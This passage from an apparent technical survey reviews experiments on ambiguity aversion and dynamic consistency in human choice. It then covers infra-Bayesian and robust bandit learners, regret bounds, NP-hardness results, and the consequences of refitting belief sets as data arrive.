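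Betting on red for both odd and even numbers wins on 66 cards. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on 67, whatever the mix, because each blue card fewer among the odd numbers means one more yellow card among the even ones. This hedge no longer works once the person learns whether the number is odd or even. If it is odd, red wins on 33 of the 100 remaining cards and blue on anywhere from 1 to 67. An ambiguity-averse consequentialist therefore starts with the hedge and switches to red.

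The experiment used a second bag, with unnumbered cards, to measure attitudes to ambiguity. This bag was also the benchmark for consequentialism, since a consequentialist should choose the same colour from it as after hearing "odd" or "even". A winning bet paid €10, but only one decision counted for each person, and it was specified in a sealed envelope from the start. Participants earned €9.62 on average, including €5 for taking part.

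Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral subjects, both rates were 21%. The pattern is clearest among the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who had chosen a hedge, of whom 17 switched to red and only 4 kept their choice.

The 47% probably understates how often people change their minds. Eighteen ambiguity-averse subjects passed both tests by betting on red from the start and staying with it, but this meant turning down a hedge that wins on one more card. Bleichrodt and colleagues think these subjects took a mental shortcut to avoid ambiguity, which cost them 5 cents on average. If such choices don't count as dynamically consistent, the share of ambiguity-averse subjects who were consistent falls to 17.6%. The corresponding figure in the published Mannheim data is 14.5%.

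The Rotterdam subjects did not know that they would get a second choice, so their first answer was a commitment rather than a plan they expected to carry out later. The experiment therefore can't distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones. Each person also heard only one of the two possible announcements. The test of consequentialism compares two bags that different participants had filled, so someone who had different beliefs about those two participants could fail the test without caring about unrealised payoffs.

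### Whether people see the change coming

Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, tested whether 58 people planned ahead when dividing tokens among colours. A transparent machine blew 20 balls around: 4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow. Subjects could watch the balls but could hardly count them. In each of 60 problems, they divided tokens among the three colours, and each token paid a stated amount if the ball drawn was its colour. They then learned one colour that the ball was not, lost their tokens on that colour, and could redistribute the rest. One problem, picked at random, determined their pay.

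Neither an expected-utility maximiser who uses Bayes' rule nor a resolute person has any reason to move the remaining tokens. Naive and sophisticated people do move them, but in different ways. In one worked example, a naive, ambiguity-averse person responds to the news by evening out the payoffs on the two remaining colours. A sophisticated person initially puts more on the least likely colour, then moves tokens towards the most likely one after the news.

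Georgalos fitted a model of each type to each person's choices. One type is expected utility with Bayesian updating. The models for the other three types take a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility over a set of beliefs. Georgalos then tested whether the best of these three fitted significantly better than the expected utility model.

| Type | People, testing at the 1% level | People, testing at the 5% level |
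|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with Bayes' rule | 28 | 23 |
| Sophisticated | 18 | 20 |
| Naive | 9 | 12 |
| Resolute | 3 | 3 |

The stricter test rejects Bayesian updating for 30 of the 58 people, and only 3 of those 30 were resolute. (Georgalos reports that 5% of the people who depart from expected utility satisfy dynamic consistency, but 3 out of 30 is 10%. The 5% is their share of the whole sample.)

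The "more than half" figure is fragile. Choosing the best of three richer models before running the test makes a rejection more likely than the stated 1% or 5% significance level implies. The test also can only reject expected utility, a particular utility function and Bayes' rule together. When Georgalos added an expected-utility type whose attitude to risk changes after the news, that type fitted best for 17% of people, and the sophisticated share fell from 31% to 24%. People who don't bother to move their tokens bias the figure in the other direction, because they look like Bayesians or resolute planners.

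The evidence for sophistication is indirect because subjects could not pay to commit to a plan. It does fit one of the Rotterdam findings, that hardly anyone who dislikes ambiguity sticks to a plan when they later prefer something else.

*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* reports a similar experiment with two allocation decisions and an ambiguous event after each. It concludes more favourably that a significant proportion of people are not dynamically inconsistent. But it counts sophisticated people as consistent, along with resolute people and expected-utility maximisers, whereas Georgalos counts sophisticated people as violating dynamic consistency. By the more generous definition, 49 of Georgalos's 58 subjects would be consistent. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* also compared paid and unpaid sessions, and found slightly more naive behaviour in the unpaid ones.

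### Whether information lowers the value of a bet

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, turned the example of the two coins into an experiment with 91 Princeton undergraduates. An urn held 50 balls of each of two colours, and a bet on the right colour paid $20. A computer drew a ball and announced its colour, truthfully or falsely depending on a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, in an unknown mix. Subjects stated what the bet was worth to them, with and without such a message, by choosing between the bet and a list of sure amounts. They also stated how much prize money they would give up to get the message or to avoid it.

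As with the two coins, the probability of winning dilates after either message under both prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating, so an ambiguity-averse person should value the bet less after hearing the message and should pay not to hear it. The median ambiguity-averse subject valued a bet on an urn with an unknown mix $2.50 lower than the same bet on the known urn. If people distrust the bag of chips as much as they distrust the unknown urn, the message should also have cut the bet's value by about $2.50.

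| | Ambiguity averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Ambiguity seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet worth less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| No change | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Bet worth more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Would pay to avoid the message | 37% | 43% | 18% |

The median change for ambiguity-averse subjects was zero, and the mean was a fall of $0.56. A minority of them reacted as predicted, while almost no neutral subjects did. This difference may be partly an artefact, because the same answer about the known urn determines both who counts as ambiguity averse and how far their value fell. Someone who overstated that answer by accident would appear in the top left cell. The payments to avoid the message don't support the theory, since neutral subjects were at least as likely to make them.

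Shishkin and Ortoleva offer several explanations. People may follow an updating rule that keeps them to their plans, like those of Hanany and Klibanoff. For any sure amount on the list, the best plan for an ambiguity-averse person is to make the same choice after both messages, so a person who keeps to that plan won't change their valuation. An infra-Bayesian agent would behave the same way. Another possible explanation is proxy updating, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer designed so that the possible messages can't all be bad news, though its current definition doesn't cover this experiment. Or people may choose whether to take in a message, and ignore those that could only hurt them.

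Subjects did respond to some messages. When the urn itself had an unknown mix, 34% of ambiguity-averse subjects raised their valuation after a message and 59% of ambiguity-seeking subjects lowered theirs. The theory makes no general prediction for this case, because the effect depends on how a person connects the urn with the bag of chips.

People sometimes prefer not to know what a truthful announcement would tell them. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), in *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, found that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible, and that its value is related to ambiguity aversion. They could not reproduce the result with information of ambiguous reliability, the kind the Princeton subjects received, or through a dislike of complexity.

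The announcement of "odd" or "even" in Rotterdam also removes a hedge. An ambiguity-averse person who expected to bet on red after either announcement would be giving up a bet with 67 winning cards for one with 66, and should pay up to 5 cents to avoid hearing the announcement. On the urn with 90 balls, the same reasoning implies paying up to a third of the prize. An experiment can therefore easily miss information aversion if the hedge it offers is worth little more than the safe bet.

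Other experiments did find that people react to ambiguity in messages. In an earlier version of Epstein and Halevy (2023), *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, people departed further from Bayesian updating when they were uncertain how informative a signal was. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, also found that ambiguous language has a significant effect. In an earlier version of that work, people reacted in much the same way when a message's reliability depended on a multi-stage lottery with known odds. This suggests that people react partly to how complicated the messages are, whether or not the odds are known.

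### What could explain the differences

The Mannheim and Rotterdam subjects behaved as prior-by-prior updating predicts, but most of the Princeton subjects did not. The Princeton subjects were probably not protecting a plan, since few people did so in the other two experiments. All three results fit a simpler explanation, that people prefer bets whose winning balls or cards they can count. In Mannheim they could count the 10 red balls, and in Rotterdam the red cards, which is also why so many people there passed up the better hedge. In Princeton they could still count 50 balls of each colour after a message of doubtful value. But this preference doesn't explain why people would pay to keep a hedge, as Kops and Pasichnichenko found, or how Georgalos's sophisticated subjects behaved.

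How well people understand hedges probably depends on the instructions. Before they could bet, the Rotterdam subjects had to correctly answer a question that explained how hedging worked, and 27% of them still chose red for both odd and even. Bleichrodt and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which people valued a coin flip between two complementary ambiguous bets below either bet alone, even though the coin flip is a perfect hedge for an agent with a belief set.

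Paying for several decisions can create unintended hedges. In Mannheim, bets on red and on "black or yellow" had a combined expected payment of €4 for any number of black balls, and so did bets on black and on "red or yellow". An ambiguity-averse person who added up the two bets would have been indifferent between the pairs, and could have been classified as ambiguity-seeking. Paying for one decision at random raises the same problem. *Randomize at your own Risk* tested whether people treat each decision separately or combine them, with more than 400 participants.

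The source of the ambiguity may matter too. In Mannheim, the experimenters filled the bucket and fixed the colours on offer, and 55% of subjects were ambiguity averse. To avoid suspicion, the Rotterdam experiment had another participant fill the bag and let subjects choose their own colours, and 32% were ambiguity averse. But in the Rotterdam bag that measured attitudes to ambiguity, red also won on half a card fewer, on average, than blue or yellow, so suspicion can't explain the whole difference. Georgalos's subjects could see the balls moving and form a rough estimate, and they were almost as likely to seek ambiguity (14 people) as to avoid it (16). Ambiguity seekers were rare in the other two experiments.

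These four experiments can't show whether people discard distributions that predicted the evidence badly, because prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating make the same predictions in all of them once one allows for the redrawing in Mannheim. Cheng points to an experiment by Yucheng Liang in which people seem to discard distributions to different degrees after different events.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, studied how people respond to evidence that builds up gradually. They had 64 finance students value options on newly listed shares, hiding the companies' names and varying the amount of price history shown. They separated two departures from expected utility: insensitivity to likelihood, which makes people treat likely and unlikely events too much alike, and pessimism, which gives the worse outcome extra weight. With more price history,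 the students became more sensitive to likelihood and moved towards expected utility, but they remained just as pessimistic.

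## Infra-Bayesian agents in bandit problems

Like the finance students, a learning agent gets its evidence a little at a time. Its designer usually wants a guarantee of how well it will do along the way. Learning theorists state this guarantee as a limit on regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. An agent that abandons its plans as it learns can fail to meet the guarantee.

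Suppose the agent plays the urn game repeatedly, with yellow paying 1 and a fresh urn each time. Thirty of the 90 balls are always red, and whoever fills the urns can choose any mix of black and yellow for the other 60. Planning to bet on black guarantees an expected 2/3 per game. An agent that updates prior by prior switches to red whenever it hears "not yellow". If every urn holds 60 black balls, it wins a third of its games. After 300 games it has about 100 instead of the expected 200 it could have guaranteed, and the gap keeps growing. More data won't help, because the agent was never wrong about which urns were possible. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps betting on black and earns the expected 2/3 per game.

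### Regret when no hypothesis is true

The simplest setting for studying regret is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. If the best arm pays μ on average, then

regret = T·μ − the agent's expected total reward.

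If an agent never stops pulling a worse arm, its regret grows in proportion to T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly, for instance like √T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero, from 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000.

Most guarantees of this kind assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. If a Bayesian agent gives the true environment any positive prior probability, its predictions about the policy it is following eventually become accurate. In a non-realizable problem, none of the agent's hypotheses is true, though sometimes this does little harm. If coin flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, an agent that assumes a coin with a fixed but unknown bias settles on a probability of 1/2, the best its hypotheses allow. But with the runs of doubling length described earlier, its predictions never converge.

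*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which another agent exploits the gap. Two unrelated yes-no questions each have the answer "yes" with probability 1/2, and a powerful predictor called Omega picks which one to ask Bob. Bob may bet on his answer, gaining 1.1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. He is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to his answers, so he expects to gain 0.05 per bet. But three times out of four he would get at least one question wrong, and Omega then asks him one he would get wrong, so he loses 0.475 per bet on average. An agent whose belief set allows for every way Omega might choose sees that any bet could lose money on average, and declines. Bob could learn to decline too, but he would need to have started with a hypothesis in which he loses three bets in four.

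### An agent with a finite list of evaluators

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems of this kind. The agent represents its beliefs as a finite list of evaluators, the pairs of a scaled measure and a constant introduced earlier. An infradistribution generally contains infinitely many such pairs, but the agent stores only the corner points because they are enough to find the lowest value. The update is linear and creates no new corners, so the list never grows.

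The designer can average hypotheses using prior weights, as before, or have the agent pool their evaluators and take the minimum over the pool. If an arm's reward is 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under another, the arm is worth 0.5 under averaging with equal weights and 0.2 under pooling. The designer can also nest the two operations, for example by averaging within each of two families of hypotheses and then pooling the results.

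In every round, the agent does the following:

1. It takes a grid of candidate policies, some of them randomised, and finds each policy's lowest expected reward over the evaluators.
2. It selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and draws an action from it.
3. It observes the result, applies the infra-Bayesian update to each evaluator and rescales.

When every arm gives a reward of either 0 or 1, the only history the agent has to remember is how many times it has pulled each arm and how many times that arm has given a 1.

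An infra-Bayesian agent with a single evaluator has no minimum to take, so it should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, giving both agents the same hypotheses and random seeds. The agents made identical choices and had identical regret. This confirms that the code is right, but it can't show that infra-Bayesian beliefs are useful.

In the interval bandit, an unknown mechanism sets each arm's chance of paying 1 anew every round. The infra-Bayesian agent knows only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. It always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, which occurs if arm 1's chance stays at 0.7 and arm 2's stays at 0.4. A Bayesian that is certain arm 1 is better could lose 0.5 per round. However, the Bayesian agents in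 this test were certain of one corner of the permitted range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The comparison therefore shows how much a Bayesian's choice can depend on its prior.

The infra-Bayesian agent stays with arm 2 no matter how often arm 1 pays more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because the mechanism might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its chance of paying once the agent switches. That is a good reason for caution in a single round, but over many rounds an agent can stay safe and still learn. Kosoy and Pathak note that Exp3, a standard algorithm, can handle problems with finitely many arms even when an adversary sets the rewards. Exp3 chooses at random and gradually favours the arms that have paid well, and its regret against the best single arm grows only like √T over T rounds. Since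 arm 2 never pays less than 0.4 on average, Exp3 would earn close to 0.4 per round or better in the long run whatever the mechanism did, and close to 0.7 if arm 1 kept paying 0.7.

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on a small version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every level of accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and never updated its beliefs.

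### The trap bandit

The trap bandit combines learning with ambiguity. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. It is compared with Bayesian agents that start with a definite probability of a risky world. The greedy ones always pull the arm with the highest expected reward, while those using Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

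| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

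The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. A pull of that arm would then yield 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. In the median run in mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the trapped arm once. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times, as expected of an agent that keeps pulling it until a catastrophe proves the world risky.

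In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It used what it learned about the arms to avoid the better one. Both arms have their lowest value in the risky world, so the agent behaves like a Bayesian that is certain of the risk. This is why its results in mostly risky worlds match those of the Bayesian with a prior of 0.99.

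The Bayesian's failure depends on a very low prior for "risky". If the chance of a risky world is α, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10α and the other arm 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian avoids the higher-reward arm when α is above 0.04. Starting with a prior of 5% instead of 1% would therefore have made it cautious without any belief set. But a designer who can't say whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5% has a reason to want an agent whose safety doesn't depend on the answer, although such an agent gives up reward in the safe worlds.

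None of these experiments tests the consistent update. The problems are stateless, meaning that the agent's actions in one round don't change the situation it faces in the next, so it never makes a multi-step plan that new information could lead it to abandon. No comparison agent combined a belief set with prior-by-prior updating. In the trap bandit, such an agent would have continued to treat the risky world as possible and been just as cautious. The results therefore show the effect of choosing by the worst case, and they would probably look much the same with an inconsistent update. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly, and they leave multi-step problems to later work.

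In learning theory, a trap usually means something worse than a loss of 1,000. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose first move sends it either to "Heaven", where it does as well as possible forever, or to "Hell", where it does as badly as possible forever. A second environment reverses the two moves. No policy has low regret in both, because the agent can't learn which environment it is in before making its first move. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do in such cases, and the usual guarantees cover only problems without traps.

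### Robust bandits

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that a learner can have sublinear regret even when each of its hypotheses describes only part of the environment. These problems now go by the name of robust bandits. A hypothesis assigns to each arm a belief set over outcomes, and the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In each round:

1. The learner picks an arm.
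2. An adversary picks any distribution from the belief set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The adversary can change its choice from round to round and react to everything the learner has done. It represents whatever the designer can't model, and doesn't have to be an actual opponent.

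Kosoy's example is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, some to the beach and some to the cinema, on separate roads. The split depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A third road crosses both and has its own fixed average traffic. Each hypothesis specifies these two averages, and the adversary chooses the split. At worst, everyone takes the road with the longer average wait, so the best setting makes the two waits equal. The learner therefore has to estimate only the two traffic averages. A stochastic bandit can't represent the shifting split. The usual methods for adversarial bandits need either a limited number of arms or a reward that depends on the arm in some regular way, but drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light's timing passes some threshold.

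The benchmark is the maxmin value of the true hypothesis. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that any arm guarantees against every distribution the true hypothesis allows. Then

regret = T·V − the learner's expected total reward, in the worst case over the adversary's strategies.

This is a weaker standard than the best single arm in hindsight, which Exp3 nearly matches. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adopts it because regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust decision processes. The paper adds that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis still takes advantage of an easy environment. For example, if an arm always gives a reward of at least 0.6, the hypotheses "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.6" are both true, and the learner has to do nearly as well as "at least 0.6" guarantees.

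An arm can also be a complete policy for a multi-step episode, which is how Appel and Kosoy cover reinforcement learning. In the urn problem, the arms would be "plan red" and "plan black". The learner picks a plan before the announcement and can't revise it afterward, so it is resolute by construction and doesn't need the infra-Bayesian update.

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each one. It maintains a set of hypotheses that it has not ruled out, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best arm for that hypothesis. It keeps playing this arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially, then discards the hypotheses that don't fit and starts again. If the chosen hypothesis is false but the outcomes fit it, the learner still earns at least the guaranteed reward, so the error does no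 harm. Outcomes that don't fit are evidence against the hypothesis.

For hypotheses that are linear in a suitable sense, Kosoy proved that the regret of this algorithm grows no faster than

(R/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √T,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on T. D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of linear constraints that each hypothesis places on the average outcome. R depends on the scale of the hypotheses. S, which is at most 1 for a ball of outcomes, measures how far the constraints are from only grazing the edge of the set of possible outcomes. When they nearly graze it, small errors matter a great deal. A line at distance 0.99 from the centre of a ball of radius 1 passes through points up to 0.14 on either side of its midpoint, while a line at distance 1 touches a single point. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound and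 can be infinite.

Ordinary linear bandits, where an arm's average reward is a linear function of the arm, are a special case. The bound for them grows with D², although other algorithms have bounds that grow with D. Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the dimension from D² to D for robust linear bandits. For episodic problems with finitely many states and actions, they also reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes. Neither result establishes whether a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time.

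### What a fast learner can handle

Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits with a learner that runs in polynomial time. The arms are the points of one ball, the outcomes are the points of another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

Their warm-up algorithm shows the main idea. The possible pairs of an arm and an average outcome lie on an unknown flat surface. The learner represents what it knows about this surface by an ellipsoid, which starts small and grows. It plays in blocks of n rounds:

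1. For each arm, it works out which average outcomes lie inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, it picks such an arm in order to learn about it. Otherwise, it picks the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best.
2. It plays that arm n times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

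A block that doesn't change the ellipsoid adds at most about √n regret, because the learner had already allowed for the outcome it got. A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can add as much as n, but each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n of them can happen. Total regret is therefore about n·log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is around T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that gives blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret of about 10,000, before constants and logarithms. The learner doesn't need to discover the whole surface, because the parts that the adversary never uses add no regret.

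A refined version ends a block as soon as the average outcome is clearly too far from the ellipsoid. This reduces regret to the order of √T, where √T is 1,000 for a million rounds, and no learner can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the T^(2/3) result, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to √T.

Choosing the arm is the hard part of the computation, because the learner has to maximise a quantity that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves one maximisation with a few quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock published a polynomial-time method for such problems in 2016.

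Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the shape made up of all probability distributions over a finite list of results.
- The arms form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

The simplex is the natural choice for an agent that sees one of several distinct results, such as the colour of a marble, so the restriction to balls excludes many ordinary problems. Exp3 can still solve these problems quickly when there are only a few arms.

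For all three changes, finding the best arm is hard even if the learner knows the true hypothesis. Suppose the arms form a cube, so each arm assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each point of a network. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the guaranteed reward increases as the numbers at linked points differ more. The best arm gives every point either −1 or 1, which divides the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding such a division is NP-hard. A fast learner with low regret could be used to solve this problem by simulating the adversary and observing which arms the learner comes to favour.

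Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another construction, each hypothesis specifies a secret group of k points in a network, and each arm is a guess at the group. Knowing the hypothesis immediately gives the best arm. Under the true hypothesis, all the points in the secret group are linked to each other, and the adversary controls the other links. The reward for a guess is the fraction of possible links among its k points that are present. The adversary can show the learner the same complete map of the network in every round. The map fits every fully linked group of k points equally well, so it doesn't reveal which one is the secret group. Guessing any of these groups would earn the full reward, but finding one is again NP-hard.

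## Agents that rebuild their belief set as data arrive

The bandit learners start with a class of hypotheses and narrow it down. Many other robust learners instead use the latest data to make a new estimate each time, then put a new belief set around it. A retailer might re-estimate demand every week and allow a margin of error around the new figure. Yanç shows that rebuilding the set this way can make an agent abandon its plan even when it revises its central estimate by Bayes' rule.

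Suppose the state is either H or L. The agent estimates the probability of H at 0.5 and allows for anything from 0.3 to 0.7. It will see a signal that points to H with probability 0.8 if the state is H and 0.2 if it is L. It then chooses between a sure 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 in H and loses 1 in L. If the signal points to H, the estimate rises to 0.8, and prior-by-prior updating turns the ends of the range into

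(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63 and (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90.

This is the inherited set. A learner that now trusts its estimate to within 0.1 would instead use a refitted set from 0.7 to 0.9. The risky option is worth 2p − 1 if H has probability p, so its value is lowest at the bottom of the range.

| | Inherited set | Refitted set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
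| Lowest value of the risky option | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Choice | The sure 0.3 | The risky option |

The agent planned to take the sure 0.3, and its later self takes the risk.

Designers have a reason to refit the belief set, because updating an inherited one may never narrow it. The venture capitalist who left open every cure rate from 0 to 1 still left them all open after seeing results from 100 patients. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* calls this belief inertia and treats it as a defect of belief sets. Peter Walley considered it a consequence of starting from total ignorance, while Susanna Rinard argues that a completely imprecise set doesn't describe a possible state of mind.

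### Bayes' rule as a shift

The conflict is easier to see in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The signal is four times as likely in H as in L, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of H by 4, which adds ln 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds of H under every distribution in the set.

| Set | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.85 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Inherited | 0.54 | 2.23 | 1.69 |
| Refitted | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1.35 |

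With more than two states, Yanç takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the average of the logarithms. The belief set becomes a region in space, and evidence moves the region without stretching or turning it. Refitting therefore agrees with updating for all possible evidence only if the refitted set always has the same shape and size around the estimate. A learner that draws a ball around its estimate in these coordinates has to keep the radius constant.

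Suppose, for example, that the agent sees two signals that cancel out, first one for H and then one for L. Bayes' rule returns every distribution to where it began, so the inherited set is the original one. A learner that narrows its set with each observation ends up with a smaller set.

Yanç turns this into a trilemma. A learner can't have all three of these properties:

- **Real ambiguity:** its belief set contains more than one distribution.
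- **Exact agreement:** refitting always gives the same set as prior-by-prior updating.
- **Convergence on the truth:** along some sequence of estimates, the whole set shrinks to a single true distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

The proof requires the sets to be closed and bounded in log-odds and to change continuously with the estimate. The possible evidence must include arbitrarily weak signals, and combinations of signals must be able to bring the log-odds arbitrarily close to any point. If no evidence bears on some comparison between states, the set's size can still depend on the estimate of that comparison.

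These conditions exclude the example, where every signal moves the log-odds by 1.39 and so is never weak, but the argument from cancelling signals still applies. The requirement that every state keep a positive probability matters more. After five more signals for H than for L, the inherited set runs from 0.998 to 0.9996. Its width in log-odds is still 1.69, but the agent is now sure enough of the state for most decisions. An agent with an inherited set can therefore learn which of two fixed states is true. The trilemma concerns learners whose estimates settle somewhere between 0 and 1.

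### When repeated updates settle down

Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, study what happens to a belief set after many updates. They show that if the agent uses the same likelihoods for every distribution, Bayes' rule alone never brings two distributions closer together, as measured by the spread of their log ratios. They also explain belief inertia by noting that every posterior has some prior that leads to it, so the set of all priors updates to itself. In log-odds, this set is the whole real line, and updating shifts the line onto itself.

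Something other than evidence has to draw the distributions together. For example, suppose that at each step there is a 20% chance that the state is redrawn, with a probability of H anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If an agent starts in total ignorance and sees no signals, its probabilities for H will range from about 0.36 to 0.64 after ten steps. Whatever set it starts with, this range approaches 0.4 to 0.6. Caprio and colleagues prove more generally that if every possible law of change brings distributions closer by at least a fixed proportion, all starting sets converge exponentially fast to the same final set.

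The convergence results also cover updates that vary from step to step. Each update must preserve inclusion, meaning that if one belief set contains another, its updated set contains the other's updated set. Each update must also keep the belief set between a fixed smallest set and a fixed largest one. At each step, the intersection of all the sets the updates could produce gives an inner bound, and the convex hull of their union gives an outer bound. If both operations are continuous, every sequence of updates approaches the region between two limiting sets, and if those limits coincide, every sequence converges to the same set. Prior-by-prior updating preserves inclusion, but maximum likelihood updating may not, because adding one distribution that assigned the evidence a higher probability can eliminate all the others.

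### What refitting costs

Yanç uses the original belief set to measure how much an agent loses by refitting. The Price of Relearning is the lowest expected value, over that set, of the best plan the agent could have committed to, minus the lowest expected value, over the same set, of the plan its sophisticated later selves will follow. In the example, after the signal points to H, the loss under the inherited set is 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04.

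For a single choice with payoffs between −1 and 1, the loss is at most twice the largest difference between the two belief sets' lowest values for the same action. That difference is 0.14 here, so the loss is at most 0.27. The loss is zero if the best action's value exceeds the next best by more than twice the error that refitting introduces into the action values.

Yanç doesn't assume that the original set was based on better information. If the refitted set is closer to the truth, the agent may gain from what would be a loss under the original set.

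Refitting can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose a shop's estimate of how strongly customers react to prices has a standard deviation of 1, and the shop allows for means within two standard deviations, or ±2. Data then halve the standard deviation. If the shop refits the range, it becomes ±1, but if it updates each of the original distributions by Bayes' rule, the range shrinks to ±0.5. The refitting shop therefore guards against a stronger reaction and charges less. In Yanç's model, low prices reveal less about customers, so the uncertainty that kept prices low lasts longer. When Yanç applied the model to supermarket sales of three brands of orange juice, the refitted ranges ended up 1.63 to 2.22 times as wide as those from updating the original distributions. The sales data can be used to measure how much refitting widens the ranges, but not how it would have changed a real shop's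 prices.

Calculating the loss takes polynomial time for a fully specified finite model. Checking whether any rewards in a given family could raise the loss above a threshold is NP-hard, even with two decision dates and two actions per state. Yanç's proof assigns an unknown reward between 0 and 1 to each point of a network and a decision to each link. The loss is the average absolute difference between the rewards at linked points. The worst case gives every point a reward of 0 or 1, so finding it means splitting the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, the same hard problem that Kosoy and Pathak used. For a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three links, so the worst loss is 2/3. The problem is easy for networks that are nearly tree-shaped.

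The proposed repair is to choose one shape and shift it with the evidence. If a statistical method would choose different shapes at different times, Yanç takes their weighted average in log-odds. In the example, averaging the two shapes with equal weights gives an original set of 0.33 to 0.70, which updates to 0.67 to 0.90. The risky option is then worth 0.33 under the inherited set, and no second set gives a different value, so the agent plans to take the risk and does. Because the repair changes both sets to make them consistent, the designer has to decide how much statistical accuracy to give up at each date.

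### Why an inherited set can still reverse a plan

The conflict in the urn example remains when the agent carries the set forward, because prior-by-prior updating is what made the agent switch from black to red.

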